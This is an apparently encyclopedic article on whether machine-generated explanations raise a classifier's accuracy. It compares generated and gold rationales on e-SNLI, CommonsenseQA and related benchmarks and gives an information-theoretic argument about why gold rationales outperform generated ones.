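# Feeding generated explanations to a classifier: when it raises accuracy and what gold explanations show

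## How a classifier that reads explanations is built and tested

An explain-then-classify system labels a text in two steps. One model, the explainer, reads the input and writes a few sentences of reasons. A second model, the classifier, reads those sentences, with or without the original input, and picks the label. Researchers call the explainer's output a rationale or an explanation interchangeably.

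The main line of experiments began in 2018 with two hopes. One was that if a label depends only on a readable text, a person can read that text and see what the decision was based on. The other was that a model might classify more accurately when given reasons, since people learn from explanations. Comparing accuracies can test the second hope, and for some years the results were poor. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) reviewed the systems that generate explanations at test time and found no sustained gains in accuracy. Large language models have since reopened the question.

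Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, the hypothesis. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) paid crowd workers to explain the correct labels of many such pairs. One pair has the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", and its label is contradiction. A worker explained: "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." A classifier could probably guess "contradiction" from that sentence without the original pair. But the worker could see the label while writing, whereas an explainer has to produce its sentence from the premise and hypothesis alone.

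### Three ways to connect the models

Camburu and colleagues built ExplainThenPredict from two separately trained networks. One writes an explanation from the sentence pair, and the other chooses a label from an explanation. This is a rationale-only pipeline, so the classifier can't use any information that the explainer leaves out of its text.

The design assumes sufficiency, which means that a rationale alone is enough to determine the label. Good explanations can lack it. In an example from Camburu and colleagues, "A woman is a person" correctly explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why the same sentence contradicts "There is no person in the park". Other rationales have label leakage, which means that their wording or form reveals the label rather than giving reasons for it. Accuracy cannot distinguish these rationales from informative ones because,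 as *REV* (2022) points out, a vacuous rationale can predict the label just as well.

An input-plus-rationale pipeline gives the classifier both the input and the rationale. The original is CAGE, a system for commonsense questions from *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (2019). Its classifier can still use the question when the rationale is incomplete or wrong. This makes the system less interpretable, because the classifier may also ignore the rationale, and the label alone doesn't show whether it did.

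A single model can also output the label and rationale together. In the PredictAndExplain system of Camburu and colleagues, one encoder feeds both a label classifier and a text decoder, and the decoder starts from the label the classifier picked. *WT5?!* (2020) generated both with T5, a pretrained model that treats every task as turning one text into another. Because no second model reads the rationale, this design cannot show whether a rationale helps a model that reads it. It is mostly used as a comparison for the pipelines.

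*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) uses I for the input, R for the rationale and O for the output label.

| System | Notation | What the label-picking model reads |
|---|---|---|
| No-explanation baseline | I→O | the input |
| Rationale-only pipeline | I→R, then R→O | the rationale |
| Input-plus-rationale pipeline | I→R, then IR→O | the input and the rationale |
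| Single model | I→OR | the input |

The notation doesn't show whether the explainer writes to support a particular label, a choice that Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) made explicit in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. A "reasoning" explainer writes from the input only, while a "rationalizing" explainer writes in support of a given label. Because the right label is unknown at test time, a rationalizing pipeline has to write one rationale for every candidate label and leave the classifier to choose among them.

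### Four accuracies, and two numbers computed from them

A pipeline's accuracy means little on its own. A fair test compares it, on the same items, with the accuracy of a comparable classifier given no explanation, the classifier given gold rationales, and the explainer answering the question itself.

The no-explanation baseline has to be comparable in size and training to the classifier that reads explanations, or a difference in accuracy may not be due to the explanations. *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility* (Kunz, Jirénius et al., 2022) fine-tuned the same small language model, BERT, in every condition and changed only the text in the explanation slot. It called the baseline a lower bound and the gold condition an upper bound, although a misleading rationale can push accuracy below the baseline. The study also varied whether the classifier was trained on gold or generated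 rationales, since training only on reliable explanations doesn't teach a classifier to discount unreliable ones.

Gold rationales are the explanations included in the dataset, usually written by a person who knew the correct label. The classifier's accuracy when given them at test time is the oracle result, which most papers treat as the upper limit for any explainer.

Many studies don't report how often the explainer's own answers are right. This matters because the explainer is often the stronger model, so a gain may show only that the explanation passed on its answer. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) do report it in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* They took one model's reasoning text, had another model delete any stated answer, and inserted the rest where a third model's own reasoning would go. The test used 100 problems that require calculating a clinical value from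 a patient note, which is not classification in the narrow sense. OpenThinker-7B got 18% right with no reasoning text and 44% with text from GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-20B itself got 45% with no reasoning text and 43% with its own, so the explanations helped the smaller model do about as well as its explainer, but no better. When GPT-OSS-20B was given OpenThinker-7B's text, its accuracy fell to 26%.

*Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023) had reported the same asymmetry on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each take several facts to answer. Flan-T5-Large scored 58% with its own explanations and 63% with those of the larger Flan-T5-XL. When the larger model was given the smaller one's explanations, its accuracy fell steadily as the share of questions with explanations rose. Human explanations helped more than either model's.

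Some recent designs allow the missing comparison between an explainer's direct answers and the results of classifiers that read its explanations. Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, paired each of four explainers with each of seven classifiers. They used GPT-4o mini in both roles, which provides both sets of results. They also told the explainers not to reveal or hint at the label.

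To compare studies with different tasks and models, two derived numbers help:

- headroom = oracle result − no-explanation baseline
- recovered share = (accuracy with generated rationales − no-explanation baseline) / headroom

Both were calculated for this reference, since the papers report only the accuracies. A recovered share of 100% would mean that generated rationales raise accuracy as much as gold ones do, and a negative share means that generated rationales lower it.

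*Identifying Self-Disclosures of Use, Misuse and Addiction in Community-based Social Media Posts* (2023) reports all the figures needed for a worked example. The task is to sort posts about opioids into six categories, such as misuse, addiction and recovery. The explanations are spans copied from the post, which makes them simpler than free text. The researchers trained two classifiers, DeBERTa and the much larger T5-11B, on posts with human-chosen spans. At test time they supplied the human-chosen span, a span generated by another T5-11B model, or a random sentence from the post. The accuracies below are for 442 posts labelled by experts.

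| Classifier | No explanation | Random sentence | Generated span | Gold span | Headroom | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.6 | 65.8 | 70.3 | 73.8 | 6.2 | 44% |
| T5-11B | 71.4 | 69.6 | 70.3 | 76.6 | 5.2 | −21% |

DeBERTa gained from spans generated by a stronger model, but T5-11B did not gain from spans generated by a model of its own kind. Even with generated spans, DeBERTa was less accurate than T5-11B reading the posts alone, so anyone able to run the explainer already had a better classifier. These differences are small, though, since 1.1 points on 442 posts is five posts. The recovered share magnifies such noise when the headroom is narrow. On a second test set of 150 posts, T5-11B scored 80.9 without explanations, 78.0 with generated spans and 84.0 with gold ones. The recovered share there is −94%, although the drop in accuracy comes from only about four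 posts.

### Why a generated rationale contains no new information

Information theory gives a general reason to expect little from generated rationales. Suppose X is the input, Y is the correct label and R is the generated rationale. The explainer's only information about the item is X, so once X is known, R provides no further information about Y. This holds even if the explainer samples randomly, because the randomness is unrelated to Y. The standard notation for this is the chain Y → X → R.

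Mutual information, I(Y;X), measures how much X reduces uncertainty about Y. The conditional version, I(Y;R|X), measures how much R still adds for someone who already has X. In the chain above it is zero:

I(Y;R|X) = 0

The information that X and R jointly carry about Y can be split in two ways, depending on which of them comes first:

I(Y;X,R) = I(Y;X) + I(Y;R|X)

I(Y;X,R) = I(Y;R) + I(Y;X|R)

The last term of the upper line is zero. Setting the two lines equal therefore leaves I(Y;R) = I(Y;X) − I(Y;X|R). Mutual information is never negative, so

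I(Y;R) ≤ I(Y;X).

This is the data processing inequality. The two sides are equal only if the rationale keeps all the information the input contains about the label.

The same limit holds for the accuracy of an ideal (Bayes) classifier, which always picks the label with the highest true probability given what it reads. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2025) proves for two classes that such a classifier never makes fewer errors on a processed input than on the original. A rationale-only pipeline can therefore at best match the baseline. In an input-plus-rationale pipeline, the probability of each label given X and R is the same as given X alone, so an ideal classifier would make the same predictions with or without R.

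The argument holds even if the explainer learned facts in training that are not in X, because the ideal classifier already has the true probability of every label for every input, and those probabilities reflect any world knowledge that bears on the label. The argument fails if the explainer looks something up, such as a news report about the claim it has to judge. R then depends on Y by a route that does not pass through X, and the chain no longer describes the system.

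### What a real classifier can still gain

Because no real classifier is ideal, *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) replaces mutual information with a quantity that depends on the predictors available. For a family V of predictors, such as all the functions a given network can compute, the usable information in X about Y is the drop in the best achievable prediction loss (average negative log-probability of the correct label) when the predictors are given X, compared with predicting without it. This equals mutual information if V contains every possible function, but if V is limited, processing X can increase the usable information.

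Their example is an encrypted message. In Shannon's sense, the ciphertext and the plain text carry the same information about any label, because unlimited computation could turn one into the other. But to a language model that cannot break the cipher, the ciphertext is nearly useless, while the decrypted text is very useful. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes the effect more cautiously, saying that processing only makes existing information more usable and so doesn't violate the inequality. The disagreement is only about wording, since the inequality applies to Shannon information, not usable information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) likewise attributes the problem to theories that assume observers have unlimited computation.

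Scarce training data has a similar effect, and here Turgeman and Tirer have a proof. They consider two classes of points, each a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, and a classifier that estimates the centre of each cloud from N labelled examples and assigns a new point to the nearer centre. With unlimited examples it becomes the ideal classifier. With finitely many, its error is approximately

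Q( √S / √(1 + (d/(2S) + 1)/N + d/(4SN²)) ),

where S measures how far apart the classes lie and Q is the upper tail of the normal distribution. Now project the points onto k dimensions, with k smaller than d, in a way that preserves the distance between the centres. The formula stays the same with k in place of d, and the error falls for every finite N. Some invented values give a sense of scale. With S = 4, N = 10 and d = 1,000 the error is about 30%. Projecting to 50 dimensions cuts it to about 7%, while the ideal classifier would make 2% errors in either case. The projection need not use any labels: unlabelled data are enough to learn it.

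An explainer may help with a text the way the projection helps with these points. It has knowledge from pretraining that a small classifier could not have learned from its labelled examples, and writing out intermediate steps lets it do computation that the classifier would otherwise have to do in one pass. The computation might help even without a second model. In Pal and colleagues' experiment, OpenThinker-7B's score rose from 18% to 24% with its own reasoning, though that is a gain of six problems out of a hundred and GPT-OSS-20B did not improve in this way. If so, the possible gain depends on the gap between the explainer and the classifier, and it should shrink as the classifier improves.

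### Why gold rationales escape the limit

The annotator reads the label Y before writing a gold rationale R, so R depends on Y directly and not only through the input X, as it would in the chain Y → X → R. I(Y;R|X) can therefore be greater than zero, and even an ideal classifier can gain from reading the rationale. In the extreme case, the annotator writes down the label itself. Hase and Bansal warn that experimenters who use human explanations at test time may credit the model with an improvement that comes from human labelling.

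Headroom therefore comes partly from knowledge and reasoning that a better explainer could supply, and partly from the label itself, which no explainer has. An experiment in *How to Train Your Fact Verifier* (2024) gives an idea of the proportions. GPT-4o wrote explanations for claims, and a smaller model then classified the claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. In one condition, the researchers told GPT-4o the correct label. In another, GPT-4o guessed the label and then explained its guess. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall, on a scale of 0 to 100.

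| Classifier | No explanation | Gain when GPT-4o had the correct label | Gain when GPT-4o guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-base | 49.18 | +10.03 | +1.84 |
| CLIP-large | 50.49 | +10.89 | +1.15 |
| LLaVA | 63.23 | +30.38 | +1.84 |

The same explainer wrote both sets of explanations, so its knowledge and fluency cannot account for the difference between the two columns of gains. Each figure comes from a single run, so gains of one or two points could be chance, but gaps of 8 to 29 points are unlikely to be. When GPT-4o guessed the label correctly, it argued for the same label in both conditions, so the shortfall must come mainly from the claims where it guessed wrong.

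### How often the explainer has to be right

An invented example puts a number on that. Suppose a share p of the rationales in a rationale-only pipeline argue for the right label. The classifier picks the right label with probability a when it reads one of these, and with probability b when it reads one that argues for a wrong label. Then

accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·b.

Suppose the classifier picks the right label 97% of the time when the rationale supports it (a = 0.97), but only 5% of the time when the rationale supports a wrong label (b = 0.05), because it rarely misreads a rationale. If 80% of the generated rationales support the right label, accuracy is 0.80 × 0.97 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.786, which is lower than the 0.84 of a baseline classifier that sees only the input. With gold rationales that always support the right label, the same classifier would score 0.97. The headroom is therefore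 13 points, and the recovered share is −42%.

The pipeline matches the baseline classifier's accuracy of 84% when p = (0.84 − 0.05) / (0.97 − 0.05), or about 0.86. The explainer must therefore support the correct label more often than the baseline classifier predicts it. An explainer that does this could output the label directly and score about 86%, without the risk that a second model misreads its explanation.

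Letting the classifier see the input raises b, because the classifier can then overrule some of the bad rationales. If it recovers the right label in 35% of the cases with a bad rationale and a stays at 0.97, the break-even point drops to 0.79. An explainer that is right 80% of the time would then raise a classifier's accuracy from 84% to 84.6%, even though the explainer is less accurate than the classifier.

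## e-SNLI: labelling sentence pairs from the explanation alone

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) contains about 570,000 sentence pairs. Its premises are image captions. Crowd workers read the captions and wrote a hypothesis to fit each of the three labels. Camburu and colleagues then paid 6,325 workers to explain the labels, and called the result e-SNLI.

### Collecting the explanations

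The workers saw the correct label, highlighted the words they considered essential to it, and then wrote an explanation that had to contain at least half of those words. The highlighting rules depended on the label, so the label shaped the explanation before the workers started writing. For a contradiction, they had to mark at least one word in each sentence, and for an entailment at least one in the premise. For a neutral pair, they could mark words only in the hypothesis, because many workers got the direction wrong and looked for details of the premise that the hypothesis lacked.

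The researchers asked annotators for explanations that make sense without the original sentence pair. For example, they preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women". This matters for a rationale-only pipeline because the classifier receives only the explanation.

Some workers pasted both sentences into a formula such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". The researchers searched the dataset for explanations that differed from such formulas by only a few characters and had these redone. They made up 11% of the total. The researchers then graded a random 1,000 explanations by hand, giving partial credit to those that included only some of the necessary reasons. The error rate was 9.62% overall but 19.55% for entailment pairs. Many entailed hypotheses just repeat part of the premise, which leaves little to explain.

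Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021) applied a stricter standard in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?* They translated a small sample of entailment pairs into formal logic and checked whether the premise and explanation together prove the hypothesis. About 37% of the explanations failed, roughly half of them only because the writer had left out a plausible step. Another 31% were valid but redundant, often because they restated the hypothesis. Neither fault necessarily makes an explanation less useful to a classifier, since a poor proof can still make the intended label obvious.

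### Accuracy with generated and gold explanations

The explainer in ExplainThenPredict is built from LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a sentence word by word. One version, Seq2Seq, encodes the sentence pair as a fixed-length vector and generates the explanation from it. The other, Attention, can use individual words of the pair as it generates the explanation. The classifier, also an LSTM, learned to predict labels from the human explanations.

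This classifier can't reliably determine the label from an explanation such as "A woman is a person", which fits both an entailment and a contradiction. But a worker explaining the contradiction could also write that the park can't be empty of people when a woman is in it, which makes the label clear. Camburu (2020) reports in her doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, that most e-SNLI explanations are of this more explicit kind. The classifier's 96.83% accuracy with gold explanations supports her claim.

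| What the label-picking network reads | Test accuracy (%) | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pair (no-explanation baseline) | 84.01 | |
| Sentence pair, in a joint model that also writes an explanation | 83.96 | |
| Generated explanation, Seq2Seq | 81.59 | −19% |
| Generated explanation, Attention | 81.71 | −18% |
| Gold explanation (oracle result) | 96.83 | |

The possible gain in accuracy is 12.82 points, but the pipelines instead lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, or about 226 of the 9,824 test pairs. This drop is small but reliable, since the standard deviations over five training runs were all below half a point.

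A rough calculation suggests where the loss arose. Suppose the classifier misread generated explanations as often as gold ones, 3.17% of the time, and its mistakes fell evenly on the two other labels. It would then pick the right label with probability 0.968 when the explanation supported that label and 0.016 when the explanation supported a wrong one. For overall accuracy to be 81.71%, the explainer must have supported the right label for about 84% of the pairs, which is the baseline's accuracy. On this assumption, the explainer judged the pairs as well as an ordinary classifier, and the loss came from the second network misreading its explanations. To match the baseline overall, the explainer would have needed to support the right label for about 86.5% of the pairs. The assumption probably underestimates the classifier's errors, because the classifier was trained on human-written explanations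 and then given generated ones, some of them garbled.

Better language models did not close the gap. *NILE* (Kumar and Talukdar, 2020) used GPT-2 as the explainer and RoBERTa as the classifier, and scored 86.22%, while RoBERTa reading the sentence pairs scored 91.49%. Both figures are higher than in 2018, but the pipeline's deficit grew from 2.3 points to 5.3. *e-SNLI-VE* (2020), which used photographs as premises, reported balanced accuracies (weighting the three labels equally) of 90.55% from gold explanations, 69.40% from the full system and 72.52% without explanations. The full system therefore recovered −17% of the gain from gold explanations, almost the same share as for text.

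The oracle result of 96.83% looks less suitable as a target when compared with human performance. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) reports that when several people labelled the same SNLI pairs, an individual's label matched the consensus 89.0% of the time, and the vote was unanimous for only 58.3% of the pairs. A network given gold explanations thus recovered the consensus label more reliably than a person reading the sentences. It could do so because the explanation writers already knew the consensus label and defended it even where the pair was ambiguous. Individual agreement is not a strict ceiling, since RoBERTa reached 91.49%, but some of the five points between RoBERTa and the oracle result may depend on votes that nobody could predict from the sentences.

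### Right labels with wrong explanations

Camburu also graded the explanations that each system generated for the first 100 test pairs. The joint model scored 34.68%, Seq2Seq 49.8% and Attention 64.27%. According to the thesis, each score covers only the pairs that the system labelled correctly, which was 80 for the joint model. The original paper gives this definition only for the joint model.

If the Attention version labelled about 82 of the 100 pairs correctly, in line with its overall accuracy, the missing credit amounts to about 29 explanations. Some of that credit was withheld from explanations that were sound but incomplete. Other explanations were wrong, but the classifier still got the right label from them. For example, one premise describes a doctor and her assistant looking through medical manuals, and the hypothesis is that a man is eating a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.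 A pipeline generated the explanation that a person can't be "looking at a medical and a book at the same time". This makes no sense and doesn't mention the sandwich, but it resembles what people write about contradictions, so the classifier correctly picked "contradiction".

In another near miss, the premise describes firefighters coming out of a subway station, and the hypothesis is that they are putting out a fire inside it. The generated explanation was that "putting out of a subway station" doesn't imply that they are putting out a fire. It scored zero because of the wrong word "putting", but the classifier still correctly labelled the pair neutral because "doesn't imply" was enough to determine the label.

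Label accuracy can exceed explanation correctness because labelling is the easier task. For the label to be correct, the explainer only has to favour the right one of three answers and use wording that shows which, whereas a correct explanation also has to get the facts of the pair right.

### What the lost accuracy buys

Camburu and colleagues presented the drop in accuracy as a trade-off for more trust. They wrote that when ExplainThenPredict gives a correct label, one can be more confident that it does so "for the right reasons". Their evidence is that the share of correct explanations rose from 34.68% to 64.27%. With about 80 graded explanations per system, that difference is too large to be chance.

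It is much less clear that the order of the two steps caused the 30-point gain. The researchers tuned the joint model only for label accuracy, but tuned the pipelines to predict the words of human explanations. Attention added 14 of the 30 points, and the experiment had no joint model with attention. Such a model, tuned for its explanations, might have done as well without losing any label accuracy. Even taken at face value, 64.27% means that the explanations lost more than a third of the available credit in cases where the label was right.

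Kumar and Talukdar's more basic objection was that the explainer must infer the correct label before it can write an explanation of it. People explain entailments, contradictions and neutral pairs in recognizably different forms, so the classifier only needs to identify the form. The explainer makes the real decision before it writes the first word, and the text may be a justification composed afterwards, much as in a joint model.

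Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, described the same weakness in systems where one model highlights words of the input and a second model sees only those words. The first model can base its decision on one phrase and highlight another that will lead the second model to the same answer. They also trained a network to guess such a system's decision from the positions of the highlights, without the words. On a four-way task, where chance is 25%, the network was right 35% to 42% of the time for three systems. The 35% came from a system whose two models, like those of ExplainThenPredict, were trained separately. The positions therefore carried some information about the decision, but this does not prove that the second models used it.

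The pipeline does guarantee that the label depends on the explanation's text. The thesis treats this more carefully than the paper does. It distinguishes a correct explanation, which argues soundly for the true label, from a faithful one, which describes how the model reached its decision, and it leaves open whether the generated explanations are faithful.

A later paper, *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (2019), gives some reason for doubt. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues altered explanations from the Attention version to contradict the originals, for instance by deleting a "not". They then used a reverse network to propose new hypotheses that might make the explainer produce the altered statements. Given the premise "A guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair" and the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the system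 explained that "Snowboarding is done outside" and chose entailment. When the hypothesis was changed to "The guy is outside", it answered "Snowboarding is not done outside" and chose contradiction.

The search found an estimated 443 distinct contradictions of this kind with realistic hypotheses, a success rate of 4.51% over the test set. The count is conservative because it includes only exact matches with the altered statements. However, the researchers found no contradictions when they looked by hand, so they may be rare in ordinary use. The snowboarding case also shows an advantage of the design, since anyone who reads the explanation can see the false statement that led to the wrong second label. But the explanation does not show why a slightly shorter hypothesis led the explainer to generate the opposite statement about snowboarding.

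### Explaining from the hypothesis alone

Camburu and colleagues also argued that a correct explanation is better evidence that a model has used both sentences than a correct label is. The workers who wrote SNLI's hypotheses to fit given labels left traces of those labels in their wording. For example, "nobody" and "sleeping" occur mostly in contradictions. A network can therefore guess many labels without seeing the premise. The researchers trained two networks on the hypothesis alone, one to predict the label and the other to write the explanation. On the same 100 test pairs, the first got 66 labels right, while the second's explanations earned a total score of 6.83. They concluded that these shortcuts are about ten times less useful for explaining than for labelling.

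Models can still often predict the label without seeing the premise. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), ELECTRA-Small, a small pretrained model, reached 61.6% accuracy from the hypothesis alone and 89.4% with both sentences. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports that a hypothesis-only BERT reached 72% on SNLI pairs and 88% on pairs generated by GPT-4.

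The tenfold difference, by contrast, did not hold for a different model. *INTERACTION* (2022) repeated the explanation test with a Transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Without the premise, the model produced 42.87 correct explanations in 100, about three quarters of the 57.45 it produced with both sentences. The 2018 network thus failed largely because it wrote badly. Many e-SNLI explanations state general facts, such as "A dog is an animal", which a model that has learned enough of them can often supply without the premise.

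## CAGE: adding explanations to commonsense questions

*Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, by Nazneen Rajani and three colleagues at Salesforce Research, describes CAGE (Commonsense Auto-Generated Explanations), which gives the classifier the question as well as a generated explanation. CAGE raised accuracy on its first benchmark, whereas the e-SNLI pipelines, whose classifiers relied entirely on generated text, lowered it.

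CAGE's absolute scores are long out of date. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found that nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks no longer distinguish the best models from one another, and that this was more common among older benchmarks. The differences between CAGE's conditions are still informative, because the study tested human explanations in more ways than most later studies did.

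### The questions and the explanations

*CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge built from ConceptNet, a database of relations between concepts. A crowd worker saw one concept, such as "river", and three others that relate to it in the same way, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". The worker then wrote one question for each of the three related concepts, with that concept as the only right answer. For "bridge", the question was where to stand on a river to see falling water without getting wet.

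Rajani and colleagues ran most of their experiments on the early version of the test, which has three answer choices. A later version has five, adding one wrong answer from ConceptNet and one that the worker made up to sound plausible. On the five-choice version, Talmor and colleagues measured 88.9% accuracy for people and 55.9% for BERT-large, their best model.

Rajani and colleagues paid crowd workers to explain the answers and called the result CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations). The workers saw the question, the choices and the correct answer. They highlighted the words in the question that justified the answer, then wrote a short explanation. For a question about why people couldn't understand a drunk man, the choices are "lower standards", "slurred speech" and "falling down", and the explanation is "People who are drunk have difficulty speaking."

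Only one worker explained each question. The web form rejected explanations that were shorter than four words or exact copies of the question or choices. The researchers also had some formulaic explanations redone. *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of explanation datasets, judged these controls notably weaker than those for e-SNLI. Unlike e-SNLI, CoS-E did not require explanations to make sense on their own, but CAGE's classifier is also given the question.

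### GPT writes and BERT answers

The explainer is OpenAI's original GPT language model. Its prompt consists of the question, the answer choices and the words "commonsense says", and the researchers fine-tuned it to continue with the human explanation. The prompt doesn't indicate which choice is correct. GPT's explanations are at most 20 tokens long, or roughly 15 words.

GPT is thus a "reasoning" explainer. Rajani and colleagues also tried a "rationalizing" explainer, whose prompt included an answer followed by "because", but they did not count its explanations as commonsense reasoning.

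The classifier, BERT, scores a separate sequence for each answer choice, made of the question, the explanation and that choice. The choice with the highest score becomes the system's answer. The explanation is the same in every sequence, so it can only help by making one choice fit better than the others.

In the main condition, BERT trained on GPT's explanations rather than human ones, so it could learn how much to rely on them. But GPT had trained on human explanations of the same training questions, so its explanations were probably better for those questions than for new ones. BERT may therefore have learned to rely on the explanations a little too much.

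### Results with three choices

The test questions have no human explanations, so the researchers could measure the oracle result only on the development set, which has 950 questions.

| Explanations in training | Explanations at test time | Accuracy (%) | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 63.8 | |
| Human | None | 65.5 | 7% |
| Generated | Generated | 72.6 | 34% |
| Human | Human | 89.8 | |

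Generated explanations raised accuracy by 8.8 points, about a third of the 26.0-point headroom. That is about 84 more correct answers out of 950, too many to attribute to chance. On e-SNLI, generated explanations lowered accuracy by about 18% of that dataset's headroom.

In the training-only condition, BERT gets no explanations at test time, so this is not an explain-then-classify system. Its gain of 1.7 points is about 16 questions and could be chance. In a Salesforce AI Research blog post, *Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning in Neural Networks*, the researchers admitted that they did not fully understand the gain. They speculated that the explanations contain information about how the world works and that BERT learns to reason from it. Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) tried the same condition with T5 on the five-choice version in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form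 Rationales*, and accuracy fell.

On the hidden test set, CAGE scored 64.7% and the training-only system 60.2%. The paper's main claim is a 10% improvement over the previous best result, which was 54.8% from a fine-tuned GPT. Part of that improvement may come from using BERT instead of GPT to choose the answer. The results table for the three-choice test set doesn't include BERT without explanations. The closest comparison with the same classifier is between CAGE and the training-only system, where CAGE led by 4.5 points, down from 7.1 on the development set.

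The 54.8% also shows roughly how well the explainer, GPT, does when it answers the questions itself. GPT did worse than BERT trained with human explanations, so CAGE's gain is unlikely to come from a stronger model's answers reaching a weaker one through the explanations. It looks more like the gain from combining two models that make different mistakes. If so, averaging GPT's and BERT's scores for each choice might have helped as much as the explanations did, but the experiments did not include that control.

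### Taking the human explanations apart

Rajani and colleagues called the oracle condition "an unfair setting" because the person who wrote the explanation had seen the correct answer. People scored 95.3% on the three-choice test set without explanations, so the 89.8% is not a ceiling for the task.

They also trained and tested BERT on parts of the human annotations, again on the development set.

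| What BERT reads besides the answer choices | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Highlighted words | 53.0 |
| Question | 63.8 |
| Question and explanations that share no word with any choice | 67.6 |
| Question and highlighted words | 70.0 |
| Explanation | 84.5 |
| Question and explanation | 89.8 |

BERT scored 84.5% without the question, only 5.3 points lower than with it. The explanation was usually sufficient to identify the answer, so most of the oracle result comes from matching the explanation to the choices. In the example of the drunk man, "difficulty speaking" is enough to pick out "slurred speech" without the question.

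People did much worse at this. Crowd workers who saw only the human explanation guessed the right answer 52% of the time. Sun and colleagues found 43% on the five-choice version, where workers could also reply that they couldn't tell. One likely reason for the gap is that BERT had trained on 7,610 explanations paired with their answers, so it could learn habits of the annotators that a newcomer would miss. For instance, some annotators explained an answer by naming the other choices and ruling them out, and a trained classifier can learn which wording goes with a rejected choice.

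The words that annotators highlighted are already in the question, so repeating them gives BERT no new text and only marks which words matter. This raised accuracy from 63.8% to 70.0%, while full explanations raised it to 89.8%. Most of the oracle gain must therefore come from what the annotators added in their own words. The 6.2-point gain from highlighting also depends partly on the label, because the annotators knew the answer when they chose what to highlight.

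With the highlighted words alone, BERT's accuracy was 53.0%, well above the 33% expected from guessing but 10.8 points below its accuracy with the whole question. The highlights thus leave out much of the information BERT needs, and they help mainly when added to the full question. Some of the 53.0% may not depend on the highlights at all, if BERT can do better than guessing from the answer choices alone.

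The 67.6% accuracy comes from the strictest condition, in which the researchers kept only explanations that share no word with any answer choice. This rules out simple word matching, and it shrank the gain over the baseline from 26.0 points to 3.8. The other 22 points may not all come from naming the answer, because the filter also removes explanations that mention a choice while giving a real reason for it, and it leaves fewer explanations to learn from. If the questions whose explanations were removed had none at all, the gain on the other questions would be larger than the 3.8-point average.

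According to the paper's text, 58% of explanations contain the correct answer, but the accompanying chart appears to show 30.0% for the correct answer, 35.0% for a wrong choice and 58.5% for either. The text may have taken its number from the wrong bar.

Even the larger figure, 58%, would not account for the whole oracle result. Suppose BERT, without the question, correctly answered every item whose explanation names the answer. To reach 84.5% overall, it would then have to get 63% of the other items right if 58% of explanations name the answer, or 78% if 30% do. Either way, BERT often found the answer from a description or a reason. A description can still give the answer away, and correcting an oracle result for that is a separate problem.

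### Misleading explanations

Misleading explanations can lower BERT's accuracy even though it also sees the question. Rajani and colleagues took a random sample of 50 examples and rewrote the explanations by hand to be misleading. Accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, a net loss of 15 questions. The sample is small, but a drop of that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

This allows a rough estimate of how reliable the explainer has to be. Suppose BERT answers correctly 90% of the time when the explanation supports the right answer, as in the oracle condition, and 30% of the time when it supports a wrong one. The explainer must then support the right answer for about 56% of the questions to match the baseline of 63.8%, and for about 71% to reach CAGE's 72.6%. These are probably overestimates, since many generated explanations are vague rather than misleading, and vague ones do less harm. But they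 show how a less reliable explainer could turn the pipeline's gain into a loss.

### The gain disappears with five choices

The five-choice version of CommonsenseQA came out shortly before the researchers submitted the final paper, and they added test results for it.

| System | Three choices, test set (%) | Five choices, test set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT without explanations | not reported | 56.7 |
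| Human explanations in training only | 60.2 | 58.2 |
| CAGE | 64.7 | 55.7 |

CAGE was now one point below the baseline. That gap is about a dozen answers on a test set of somewhat more than a thousand questions, so the result is weak evidence that the explanations did harm, but much better evidence that the large gain had gone. When the number of choices rose from three to five, the training-only system fell 2.0 points and CAGE fell 9.0. The two systems use the same kind of classifier, so CAGE's larger drop most likely comes from the generated explanations.

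One plausible cause is that GPT now had four wrong answers to avoid instead of two. Another is that a worker had written one of them to sound right. If GPT's explanations supported a plausible wrong answer more often, they would lead the classifier to choose it more often, as the misleading explanations did.

BERT also failed in the opposite way. On the five-choice version, the researchers found cases where the generated explanation contained the correct answer but BERT chose another. A classifier trained on unreliable explanations can learn to give all explanations less weight, including good ones. This loss arises in the classifier, so a better explainer would not remove it unless the classifier also learned to rely on the improved explanations.

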